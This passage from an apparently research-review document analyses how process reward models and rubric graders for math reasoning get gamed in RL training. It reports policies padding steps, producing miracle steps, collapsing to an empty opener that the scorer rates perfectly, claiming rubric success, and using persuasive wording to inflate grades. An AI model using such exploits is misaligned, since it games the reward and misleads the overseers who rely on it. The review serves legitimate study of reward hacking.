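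|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| Outcome reward alone | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Mixture of step scores and outcome | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Credit before the first error | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The mixture did worse than the outcome reward on all three models, which Liu and colleagues say agrees with what Ye and colleagues found. Credit for correct beginnings did better, but some of its gain comes from not dividing advantages by the standard deviation. That change alone raised the outcome reward's results to 34.0% on the smaller base model and 37.0% on the larger. Credit for correct beginnings beat those results by 1.4 and 1.0 points. On the larger model, most of the gain comes from a single competition set.

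With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the policies' success rate also rose, from 49.9% to 53.4% on the smaller base model and from 53.3% to 59.9% on the larger one. We would expect this improvement if the rule preserves promising approaches that happened to fail.

All of these results measure final answers. The method never runs the scorer on a solution with a right answer, so flawed positives keep their full reward. The detector could also check those solutions, and a more recent method for mathematics, *BoT-GRPO* (2026), seems to use it that way. *BoT-GRPO* adds a step reward to the outcome reward, and once a language model marks a step as wrong, every later step scores zero. In the flawed positive, only the plan in step 1 would earn a step reward, though all three steps would still share in the reward for the right answer.

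### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, so the outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the outcome reward alone. This rule is nearly the reverse of the gate in *ReCode*.

When every solution in a group is wrong, training sums the step scores into returns as usual and standardises the returns across the group. Suppose the group contains only the two wrong solutions to the pens problem.

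| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good beginning: return | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Good beginning: advantage | +1.97 | +0.61 | −0.76 |
| Wrong throughout: return | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wrong throughout: advantage | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.76 |

Training encourages the two sound steps and discourages the rest, as a developer would want. But the rule uses the raw sum of step scores again, so padding can once more raise a solution's returns. If the second solution ends with four harmless steps that score 0.9 each, its three wrong steps have returns of 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, above the group average of 2.34. Training then encourages all three wrong steps and discourages every step of the better solution.

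Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the returns for a problem equally does not change the advantages their method computes. The proof does not cover padding, which raises the returns in one solution but not in the others. The policy has many chances to exploit this. Their smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. However, its solutions were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding during training.

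They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The accuracies below are averages over six benchmarks, taken from their published results for the smaller model.

| Reward in training | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Summed step scores, standardised | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The outcome reward alone averaged 24.8%, and a GRPO variant that corrects some of GRPO's biases averaged 26.6%. The gate therefore matters much more than how the step scores are combined. Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20% for their full method, but that figure averages relative improvements and depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The gain over the outcome reward is 3.0 percentage points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger.

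Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also measured step quality, by having a second scorer, Math-Shepherd's, rate the solutions. They compared their gated method with training on the product of the step scores, and both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the scorer it had trained against but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. The gated policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A large gap between two scorers is a useful sign of hacking, but the gated policy's smaller gap does not establish that it reasons well, since Math-Shepherd's scorer misses many errors and nearly all of these solutions end in wrong answers.

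### What a policy can still exploit

A gate prevents wrong answers from receiving a process reward, but right answers are still scored against each other, and a policy can score higher by changing its style. Tan and colleagues showed how much this can matter by replacing the judge's scores with useless ones while still comparing only right answers. The table gives OlympiadBench accuracy in these runs, in per cent.

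| Signal added to the outcome reward | Best result | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| The judge's marks | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |
| Random marks on three levels, right answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |

Rewarding length for all answers made the policy collapse. Restricting the same reward to right answers prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still 2.5 points lower than with no extra signal. The gate therefore limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't remove it. The test with random marks also addresses the objection to the main result that any extra difference among right answers might have helped.

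The judge's marks may have had some influence on style too. Solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens with separate comparison, compared with at most about 1,700 when Tan and colleagues multiplied the two rewards. The extra text could be careful working or text that merely impresses the judge. In the comparison with human marks, the judge showed almost no preference for length, but those solutions came from a policy that had not yet trained against it. (A later section covers how much style alone can change a score.)

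A gate is also only as reliable as the answer check it depends on. In programming, a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests earns both the outcome reward and the process reward.

The first-error rule is weakest when the detector finds an error too late. Liu and colleagues compared the detector with OpenAI's o1 on about 300 wrong solutions from the first three passes through the data, and the detector stopped later than o1 in 9.3% of them. A frozen detector keeps missing the same kinds of error, and training can favour those errors. Because the 9.3% figure covers all three passes together, it doesn't show whether late detections became more common as training went on.

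The value of α limits how much reward the policy can get from such errors. At 0.5, a missed error never brings as much reward as a right answer, but when the policy cannot solve a problem, it gets the most reward from a long stretch of accepted steps. Raising α to 0.9 reduced the smaller base model's average accuracy from 35.4% to 33.0%, which is lower than with the outcome reward alone.

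## Grading whole solutions against a rubric

Instead of scoring each step, a developer can have a language model read the whole solution and give its reasoning a single grade. Tan and colleagues added such a grade to the outcome reward. Other researchers have used one to replace the outcome reward, to lower the reward for flawed positives (correct answers reached through faulty reasoning), or to train models on proofs, which have no final answer to check.

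### Right answers without a derivation

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the outcome reward and then looked for flawed positives in its solutions. They were most concerned about what they call miracle steps. After invalid or disconnected reasoning, the solution suddenly states the right result without deriving it. In one of their examples, a solution solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and gives x = 73, the right answer, in the next line. On the pens problem, such a solution might calculate 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 15 = 31, then conclude that Mara has 33 pens left. (The final version, which Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) published under nearly the same title at ACL, a conference on language processing, has the same main results.)

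To find such patterns, the team collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer. Four doctoral students then checked the solutions and sorted the flawed positives by type. They could also describe types the list had missed.

| Type of flaw | What happens | Number found |
|---|---|---|
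| Neglected preconditions | The solution divides by x, for example, without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The solution tests a few cases and claims a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | The right result appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | The solution assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral, and this happens to fit | 18 |
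| Errors that do not affect the answer | A mistake is irrelevant to the result, or two mistakes cancel | 15 |

The flawed positive in the pens problem, where two false calculations cancel, belongs to the last type.

Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come from answers the model can already recall. To test this, they made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw. If this comparison uses the 21 solutions in the table, the gap is about four solutions.

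The test shows that the model can often produce the right answer without reasoning, but not that the model has memorised the answer. Mang and colleagues argue that the answers are too varied for guessing to explain the result, though they acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. One of their examples suggests estimation. For an AIME 2024 problem that asks how many integers up to 2024 have a certain property, the model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. The correct answer, 809, is two fifths of 2024, rounded down, so a model that tries simple fractions of a number in the question could reach it without having seen the answer before. Whether the model memorises or estimates, an outcome reward reinforces answering without reasoning.

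### From rubric to reward

The team's remedy is a grader called the Rubric Reward Model, which they built in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. It sees the problem but no reference solution, and its instructions are to allow any valid method and to name specific actions, such as stating the theorem used. The researchers removed about 1,000 of 10,000 problems because Gemini's own answer was wrong.
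2. Gemini grades sample solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. When people checked 1,320 of the grades, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. A second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learns to reproduce the grades, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrinks as its grade moves away from Gemini's.

During policy training, the grader reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution. Its grade, divided by ten, is the only reward. It replaces the outcome reward, so no program checks the final answer.

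The sample rubric in Gemini's instructions gives 1 point for the strategy, 6 for the calculations and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. The next table applies those weights to plausible grades for the previous section's four solutions to the pens problem. The flawed positive gets 1 point for its plan, none for its two false calculations and 2 for its conclusion. The baseline is the average of the four rewards.

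| Solution | Grade | Advantage with the rubric grade | Advantage with the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sound | 1.0 | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Right but flawed | 0.3 | −0.18 | +0.50 |
| Wrong with a good beginning | 0.6 | +0.13 | −0.50 |
| Wrong throughout | 0 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

Training on the grade discourages the flawed positive and encourages the solution that has a wrong answer but only one slip. But credit assignment is still as crude as with the outcome reward. Every step in a solution receives the same advantage, so training discourages the sound plan in the flawed positive along with its two errors.

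The grader also makes many mistakes. Mang and colleagues tested how well it detects flawed positives, counting any grade below 10 as a detection. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a prompted Qwen3-4B and 0.38 for an existing process reward model. Of the right-answer solutions that the grader gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed.

### Fewer miracle steps, but not fewer flawed positives

Mang and colleagues trained the same starting model on about 9,000 problems, once with the outcome reward and once with the rubric grade. Their main measure is Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy trained on outcomes scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubric grades scored 62.6%. When only the final answer counted, they scored 57.9% and 83.9%.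 The policy trained on outcomes therefore found the right answer to many problems without ever writing a solution that Gemini accepted.

Gemini had also written the rubrics and graded the sample solutions, so the researchers tested it as a judge by having people label about 860 solutions with correct final answers. Gemini caught 97% of the flawed solutions, but 93 of the 388 it flagged were sound according to the human labels. It was about equally strict with both policies.

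The few flaws Gemini misses matter more when one correct solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always through faulty reasoning, and Gemini has an independent 3% chance of missing the flaw each time, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one of those solutions. The absolute figures may therefore be too high. But this is unlikely to explain why the policy trained on rubrics did better, because eight of the nine flawed solutions that Gemini accepted came from the other policy.

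The human labels also allow a comparison that the paper does not make.

| Right-answer solutions, as labelled by people | Trained on outcomes | Trained on rubric grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Share flawed | 37.7% | 33.5% |

The policy trained on rubric grades produced sound solutions more often, but its share of flawed solutions fell by only four percentage points, which could be chance. These labels were meant to test Gemini, not the training, but they are the best available evidence of how often a typical right answer still rests on faulty reasoning.

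The 71% reduction in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, comes from a separate count by Gemini. Neglected preconditions also fell, from 232 to 113, while errors that do not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. The counts exclude solutions that received a perfect rubric grade from Gemini. Training raises these grades, so it may also have moved some flawed solutions into the excluded group. The reduction in miracle steps is probably real, but the rubrics seem to have changed the kinds of flaws more than their overall frequency.

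The policy trained for only 200 steps against a frozen grader, whereas the policy that Tan and colleagues trained on a judge's marks alone collapsed only after step 600. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the rubric grade would still work as a reward in longer training.

### Penalising right answers with flawed reasoning

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, kept the answer check and trained a second model to find the flawed positives among the solutions that pass it. To measure how common these are, they first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outcome reward and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge its solutions. Accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed at around 30% of right answers. This fits the earlier evidence that training on outcomes does not necessarily make faulty reasoning more common, although the training did not eliminate such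 reasoning either.

Their detector was trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and returns the position of the first error, if there is one. Qwen3-32B labelled each training solution three times, and the researchers kept only those on which all three labels agreed. The detector earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If it correctly flagged a flawed solution but put the error in the wrong place, it lost part of the reward, which made guessing less rewarding. On a benchmark of ProcessBench solutions with right answers, it caught 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. The untrained model caught more, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

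In policy training, a sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a flawed positive earns 0 after a penalty of 1, and a wrong answer earns −1. Whether training encourages the flawed positive depends on the other solutions in the group. The table shows its advantage in groups of eight, before any division by the spread.

| Other solutions in the group | Outcome reward alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
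| 1 sound, 6 wrong | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| 3 sound, 4 wrong | +1.00 | +0.13 |
| 6 sound, 1 wrong | +0.25 | −0.63 |

The advantage turns negative once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues want this shift because they think flawed positives help the policy learn while it can rarely solve a problem properly. But a harsher penalty scored higher in their tests. With the smaller policy, the average score was 32.1 with the outcome reward alone, 36.8 with the standard penalty, and 39.6 when flawed positives earned −1/3 instead of 0.

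The penalty also raised Qwen2.5-32B's average final-answer accuracy over six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%. *FAPO* also measured flawed positives in the trained policies, unlike most of the work in earlier sections. Qwen3-32B judged every correct answer, and people checked 20 from each policy on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judge: outcome reward | Judge: with the penalty | People: outcome reward | People: with the penalty |
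|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The judge had also labelled the detector's training data, so a policy that learned to get past the detector might get past the judge too. The independent human check found a difference in the same direction, but 15 flawed solutions against 9 could still be chance. The penalty had the least effect on multiple-choice questions, where guessing works best.

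Ding and colleagues also tried a finer reward, based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. Progress stalled after early gains because the policy skipped the steps it wasn't confident about. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution gives a policy less to exploit. Under the main method, solutions became shorter during training.

### Proofs and a grader that names faults

When DeepSeek dropped process reward models for R1, it could still check final answers automatically. That doesn't work for proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion and only the reasoning can be right or wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. An alternative is to use formal proof programs such as Lean, which guarantee the correctness of any proof they accept. Seed-Prover used formal proofs to solve five of the six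 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). But programs like Lean require the model to write in a formal language, and DeepSeek wanted to improve ordinary mathematical writing.

The grader, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The verifier uses the same rubric for all problems and needs no reference solution. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer its score was to theirs.

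Under this reward, a verifier could invent a fault in a flawed proof and still earn full reward for giving the right score. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier produced both these quality ratings and part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from reports that it rates more highly without their being better.

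The policy, called the generator, writes a proof and then evaluates it in the verifier's format. For a correctly formatted response, its reward is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-evaluation)

DeepSeek added the second part because the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

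| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correctly claims 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Reports the faults and claims 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | Reports the faults and claims 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims 1 | 0 |

Training alternates between the generator and the verifier. As the generator improves, it writes proofs with subtler faults, and these become new training data for the verifier. To label them, the verifier analyses each proof many times and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to human experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well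 with expert judgement but gives no figures. The verifier has to be retrained repeatedly, a requirement DeepSeek had criticised in process reward models.

Repeating the analysis catches faults that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so it is important to remove them. If each analysis has a 5% chance of inventing a fault, a correct proof has only a 4% chance of passing all 64.

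The meta-verifier does not help with faults that the verifier never finds. A proof with such a fault gets the label 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the same mistake. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a 2026 paper on training with failed demonstrations, describes earlier work in which repeated refinement converged on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader judged essentially correct.

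For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results show that a learned grader can help train a model to write proofs at a high level. However, DeepSeek published no comparison with a model trained without the verifier or the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

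A smaller project suggests that a simpler grader can work too. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, which GPT-OSS-20B graded out of 7 against rubrics Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, and 57% when given much more compute to refine its proofs. But it had first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it also benefited indirectly from DeepSeek's verifier.

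### Padding and persuasion

Each solution gets only one grade, so a policy cannot collect extra reward for empty steps or for splitting one calculation into ten. But the grade may not penalise padding, and a rubric that awards points for whatever a solution mentions can encourage longer answers.

Solutions became longer with rubric grading, both in Mang and colleagues' work and in *QED-Nano*. Mang and colleagues reject padding as the explanation because longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more errors, which could produce this correlation even if the models were padding. A better test would be to add harmless text to finished solutions and check whether their grades rise.

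In medicine and science, rubrics have rewarded quantity over quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the weighted share of rubric criteria that a grader marked as met. Even when the grader was a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who did not see it preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant.

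The problem was worse with a weak grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrongly credited cases, the grader treated something as stated when the answer had left it out. In mathematics, a grader making the same mistake would accept a miracle step because it would fill in the missing derivation itself.

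A policy can also simply claim success. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies whose responses included claims of being correct or satisfying the rubric. When a model regraded these responses under instructions not to reward such claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Confident writing can raise a grader's scores even when the model that wrote it was not trained against that grader. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of mathematics solutions, and persuasive wording led all of them to score wrong solutions higher. GPT-4o was affected least, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Deliberate persuasion may not be necessary. In a test of 14 judges that handle both images and text, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by an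 average of 12.7 percentage points, and adding a persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter instead, so better graders may reduce the problem.

One proposed defence is to change the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria at each training step and found that removing 30% to 50% worked best. This makes it harder for a policy to specialise in a few easy criteria. It would presumably do little against a style that makes the grader more lenient on every criterion.

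### Other valid methods and the cost of grading

A rubric based on one known solution can penalise another valid method. An example rubric in *QED-Nano* gives four of seven points for proving that a sequence is bounded and two for proving that it is periodic. A correct proof that needed neither fact would get at most one point from a grader that followed the rubric literally. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an automated proof grader with a similar problem. Its instructions told it to look for the key steps in the grading guidelines, and it credited proofs that differ from the reference solution only after a later revision aligned it with human grades. Mang and colleagues reduce the risk by generating rubrics without a reference solution, but a rubric can still reflect the first method the model finds when writing it. Their grader is also frozen, and they warn that it may undervalue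 new but valid reasoning as the policy improves.

The amount of computation needed for grading varies widely. Mang and colleagues call Gemini once per problem to write the rubric, and a small model then reads each solution during training. They estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem. Ding and colleagues report that their detector added less than 20% to training time, even though it wrote about 3,000 tokens per solution and the solutions themselves averaged 1,100 tokens in the smaller policy's run.

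DeepSeekMath-V2 requires far more resources. It has 685 billion parameters and needed expert labels at several stages, and Qu and colleagues call its training process difficult to reproduce. The search it uses on the hardest problems takes additional compute after training. Each round can produce 512 refined proofs, and if each proof gets 64 analyses, one round on one problem takes 32,768 analyses.

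## Stress tests of process reward models

Developers often don't find out that a scorer can be gamed until a policy games it during training. In a stress test, researchers look for such weaknesses deliberately, either by editing finished solutions to see how the scores change or by training a policy on the scores alone. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used both methods on open scorers from Skywork and from Alibaba's Qwen team.

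### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the edits change only the presentation, so the score should stay the same. The other four break the link between the solution and the question or add an unfounded assumption, so the score should fall. GPT-4o also checked that each edit worked as intended, and people inspected the cases where the score changed by more than 0.5.

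Both scorers in this test have 7 billion parameters, but they measure different things. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step. The Qwen scorer is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The table shows the average change in score after each edit.

| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
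|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in presentation hardly affected either scorer's results. But when GPT-4o inserted an unfounded assumption, the Skywork scorer lowered its score by only 0.15 on average. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers in the problem are both above 20. If the calculation then continues as before, the chance of a right answer barely changes, so a scorer that predicts success should barely lower its score. Such a scorer would be poor at catching flawed positives, since many of them contain an unsupported step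 that doesn't affect the answer.

The Qwen scorer caught most of these assumptions, but its score fell by only 0.32 when the solution belonged to another question. In one example, the solution calculates how far a man walks to work, but the new question asks for the length of a red rope. The arithmetic is still correct, so a scorer trained to find wrong steps may find none. The score fell by 0.85 when the question was still about the man's walk but gave different distances, so the first step directly contradicted it.

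The paper contradicts itself about the swapped questions. Its text says the Skywork scorer reliably penalises them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen scorer largely misses them. But the averages above suggest the opposite. The Skywork scorer's average drop was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. The results therefore do not settle which scorer handles swapped questions better.

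Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen scorer, which reacted strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions. Its results suggest that it finds many local errors but often fails to detect when the steps don't answer the question.

Extra steps can raise a solution's score, even though extra words have little effect. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted steps that restated or rechecked earlier work into solutions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and a third benchmark. The Qwen scorer's rating of the solution rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Many of these rises may be small in absolute terms, because the team had deliberately corrupted half of the solutions, and 10% of a low score is not much. How the step scores are combined probably matters too. The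 mathematical analysis in *EST-PRM* treats a solution's score as the average over its steps, so adding high-scoring steps can raise it. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, which isn't raised by adding steps.

Shihab and colleagues tested five scorers and found that the main weakness varied among them. Math-Shepherd's scorer reacted most to the order of the steps. Rearranging steps that did not depend on one another lowered the correlation between its scores and correct answers from 0.38 to about 0.23.

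### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on problems from AIME 2024, with step scores as the only reward. One run used a smaller Skywork scorer with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer from the editing test.

With the Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy on AIME 2024 never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of its 30 problems. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions that looked mathematical but were wrong.

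With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest step score, so a reply whose only step contained no error scored well. Policies trained with PURE, which uses the same rule, ended up giving similarly empty replies.

GRPO also makes such a collapse hard to reverse. When every solution in a group is the same line with the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no gradient to move the policy away from that line.

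Judges that see the correct answer can also be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy collapsed to producing only openers such as "Solution" because a 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them, even though it had a reference answer.

### How much of the gain was style

A policy might get high scores for wrong solutions because it has learned to choose steps that the scorer rates highly, or because it has learned phrases that the scorer overrates. To separate these explanations, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from the policy trained with the Skywork scorer, without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. They used AIME 2025 problems, which were not part of the training.

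| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. But content here means only whatever survives rewording, including the choice and order of the steps and the amount of working shown, none of which has to be correct. Accuracy on the training problems was near zero, so most of the 57% probably does not reflect better mathematics either.

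The 43% is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers did not reword the untrained policy's solutions for comparison. If rewording any text slightly lowers this scorer's ratings, some of the loss did not come from training. The larger Skywork scorer's ratings fell by 0.02 when ordinary solutions were reworded. Subtracting 0.02 from the loss here would reduce the share due to style to about 38%.

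This result differs from that of the editing test, in which rewording hardly mattered. The scorers differed in size, which could explain part of the gap, but the solutions differed too. The editing test used ordinary solutions that no policy had adapted to a scorer, while training had selected wording that this particular scorer overrated. A scorer can therefore pass a test on ordinary text and still overrate certain wording that training will select.

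A separate test searched for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well on the small Skywork scorer but failed on the Qwen scorer, even though the trained policy learned to exploit the Qwen scorer in fewer than 100 steps.

### Limits of the training runs

The runs show what behavior the two scorers allow, but not what would happen if the same scores were added to an outcome reward, which is how most developers would use them. The policy was also small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so honest attempts had little chance of earning a high reward.

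The effect of adding an outcome reward depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. Suppose training adds 1 for a right answer to the Qwen scorer's rating. The empty line still earns 1.0, while a policy that attempts the problems earns its success rate plus its average score. To beat the empty line, its solutions must average more than 0.97 if it solves 3% of the problems, but only more than 0.25 if it solves 75%. An outcome reward could therefore have done little for this policy on these problems, but it might well prevent the same collapse in a stronger policy or on easier problems.

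Another difficulty is that a stronger policy's reasoning may not resemble the text the scorer learned from. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues used process reward models to guide seven language models as they solved problems. The scores helped models trained to follow mathematical instructions, but they did not help reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. The researchers did not train the models on the scores, so the test shows weak guidance rather than hacking.

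*Reward Under Attack* appeared as a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but its two training runs are limited evidence for general claims. The finding about empty replies is better supported because other teams have seen the same behaviour with other scorers.

### A task in which the true process reward is known

In mathematics, researchers have to estimate the quality of reasoning, usually with people or another model. The preprint *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate that quality exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the strength of the login and the number of earlier violations. The language model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

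Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can check them all and find every minimal reason for a decision. A minimal reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer settle it if any feature were removed. For example, if the rules block every intern who has not logged in, "intern" and "no login" together form a minimal reason, provided neither is enough alone.

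The true reward depends on which features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation cites eight features, but only three of them matter. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its reward is 0.55. If it had cited only the three relevant features, it would have earned 1.

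Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the checker in seven ways. Two of the faulty checkers can be gamed by citing too many features. The sufficiency checker scores an explanation by how far the cited features settle the decision, so citing all ten earns full marks, and the recall checker measures recall but not precision. An outcome-only checker checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. A noisy one makes random mistakes about which features the explanation cites, and a coarse one cannot tell related features apart. Another uses an outdated set of rules with one rule missing. The last uses a small Claude model, instead of the original program, to pick out the cited features.

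Before training, the researchers audited each checker on test explanations whose true rewards they knew, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. They measured how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error, and whether it rated explanations too high or too low on average. They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each checker as the reward, starting from a version with a true reward of 0.731. The exact checker also scored every attempt, but its scores affected training only in the runs that used it as the reward.

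| Fault in the checker | Prefers the worse explanation | Average misrating | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Rewards sufficiency | 20.9% | +0.185 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 19.3% | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Rewards the right decision only | 45.3% | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 8.0% | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 19.2% | −0.060 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
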